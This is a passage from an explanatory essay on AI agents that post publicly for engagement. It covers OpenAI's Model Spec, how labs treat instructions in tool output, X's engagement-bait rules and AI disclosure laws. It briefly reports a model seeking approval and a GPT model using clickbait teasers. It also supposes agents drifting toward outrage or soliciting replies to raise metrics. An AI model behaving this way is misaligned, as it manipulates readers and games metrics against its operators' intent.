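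The version of OpenAI's Model Spec in force in December 2026 dates from 29 October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. Mowshowitz quotes a passage criticizing a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", because it fails people in situations they did not foresee. GPT should consider how a user might respond after learning more or thinking again, but should leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. An agent whose operator wants followers and whose readers want outrage would be a difficult case.

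The two companies differ slightly on material that a model fetches with its tools. Anthropic tells its models never to treat instructions in such material as commands. OpenAI's October 2025 update allowed models in some cases to treat a relevant tool's output as having implicit authority, provided this fits what the user intended. A public agent usually receives comments through a tool, so an operator who uses an OpenAI model would do well to state that comments carry no authority.

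OpenAI has also started to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, and released a set of tests for this in March 2026 (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). In the same month, it changed GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". The phrase is typical of clickbait, and the model was using it six months after OpenAI had told its models not to have objectives such as attracting clicks. OpenAI's notes don't explain the habit, which might have come from training on popular web text or on users' reactions.

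### X's action against engagement bait

Platforms can change how much people gain from attracting attention. X shares revenue with some of its users, and Törnberg told Ars Technica that such payments were already leading people to use AI to produce posts designed only to attract attention. Tangermann (2025), in *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*, quotes Törnberg's prediction that such material will take over as models improve.

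In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that anyone who solicits engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies, will lose their place in the revenue programme. X will also refer the account to its policy team for suspension. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X uses Grok to find the violations. X also sends the income from copied posts, including viral text posts, to the original author. Bier said that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in the latest payment period.

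These rules apply to agents as well as people, and they target two of the easiest ways to raise a count. An agent that learned to ask for replies or to repeat a viral joke would lose money for its operator. That gives the operator a reason to notice, which is probably more effective than an instruction to the agent. The announcement included no figures on how often Grok flags posts that follow the rules or misses posts that break them.

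The rules do not address agents that become angrier or less careful because angry or careless posts do well. They also do little to restrain an operator who wants influence and does not need the revenue, except through the threat of suspension. A ban on explicit requests gives agents and people a reason to find subtler ones, such as ending every post with a provocative question.

### Disclosure laws in the EU and US states

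Disclosure laws mostly require operators to reveal that an AI is involved. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, developers must design systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

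Under the exception for reviewed text, an operator who approves each of a public agent's posts and accepts responsibility for it may not have to label the text, even if the agent chose the subject, wrote the post and picked the tone based on last week's likes.

A narrower California law, in effect since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. An agent used only to gain followers may fall outside the law. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose this when a consumer clearly asks.

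The closest European rule on metrics is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems. A reader in Europe can therefore find out roughly why a post appeared in the feed. None of these laws requires an operator to disclose that the agent behind the post is trying to collect likes, or that its instructions change when it doesn't get them.
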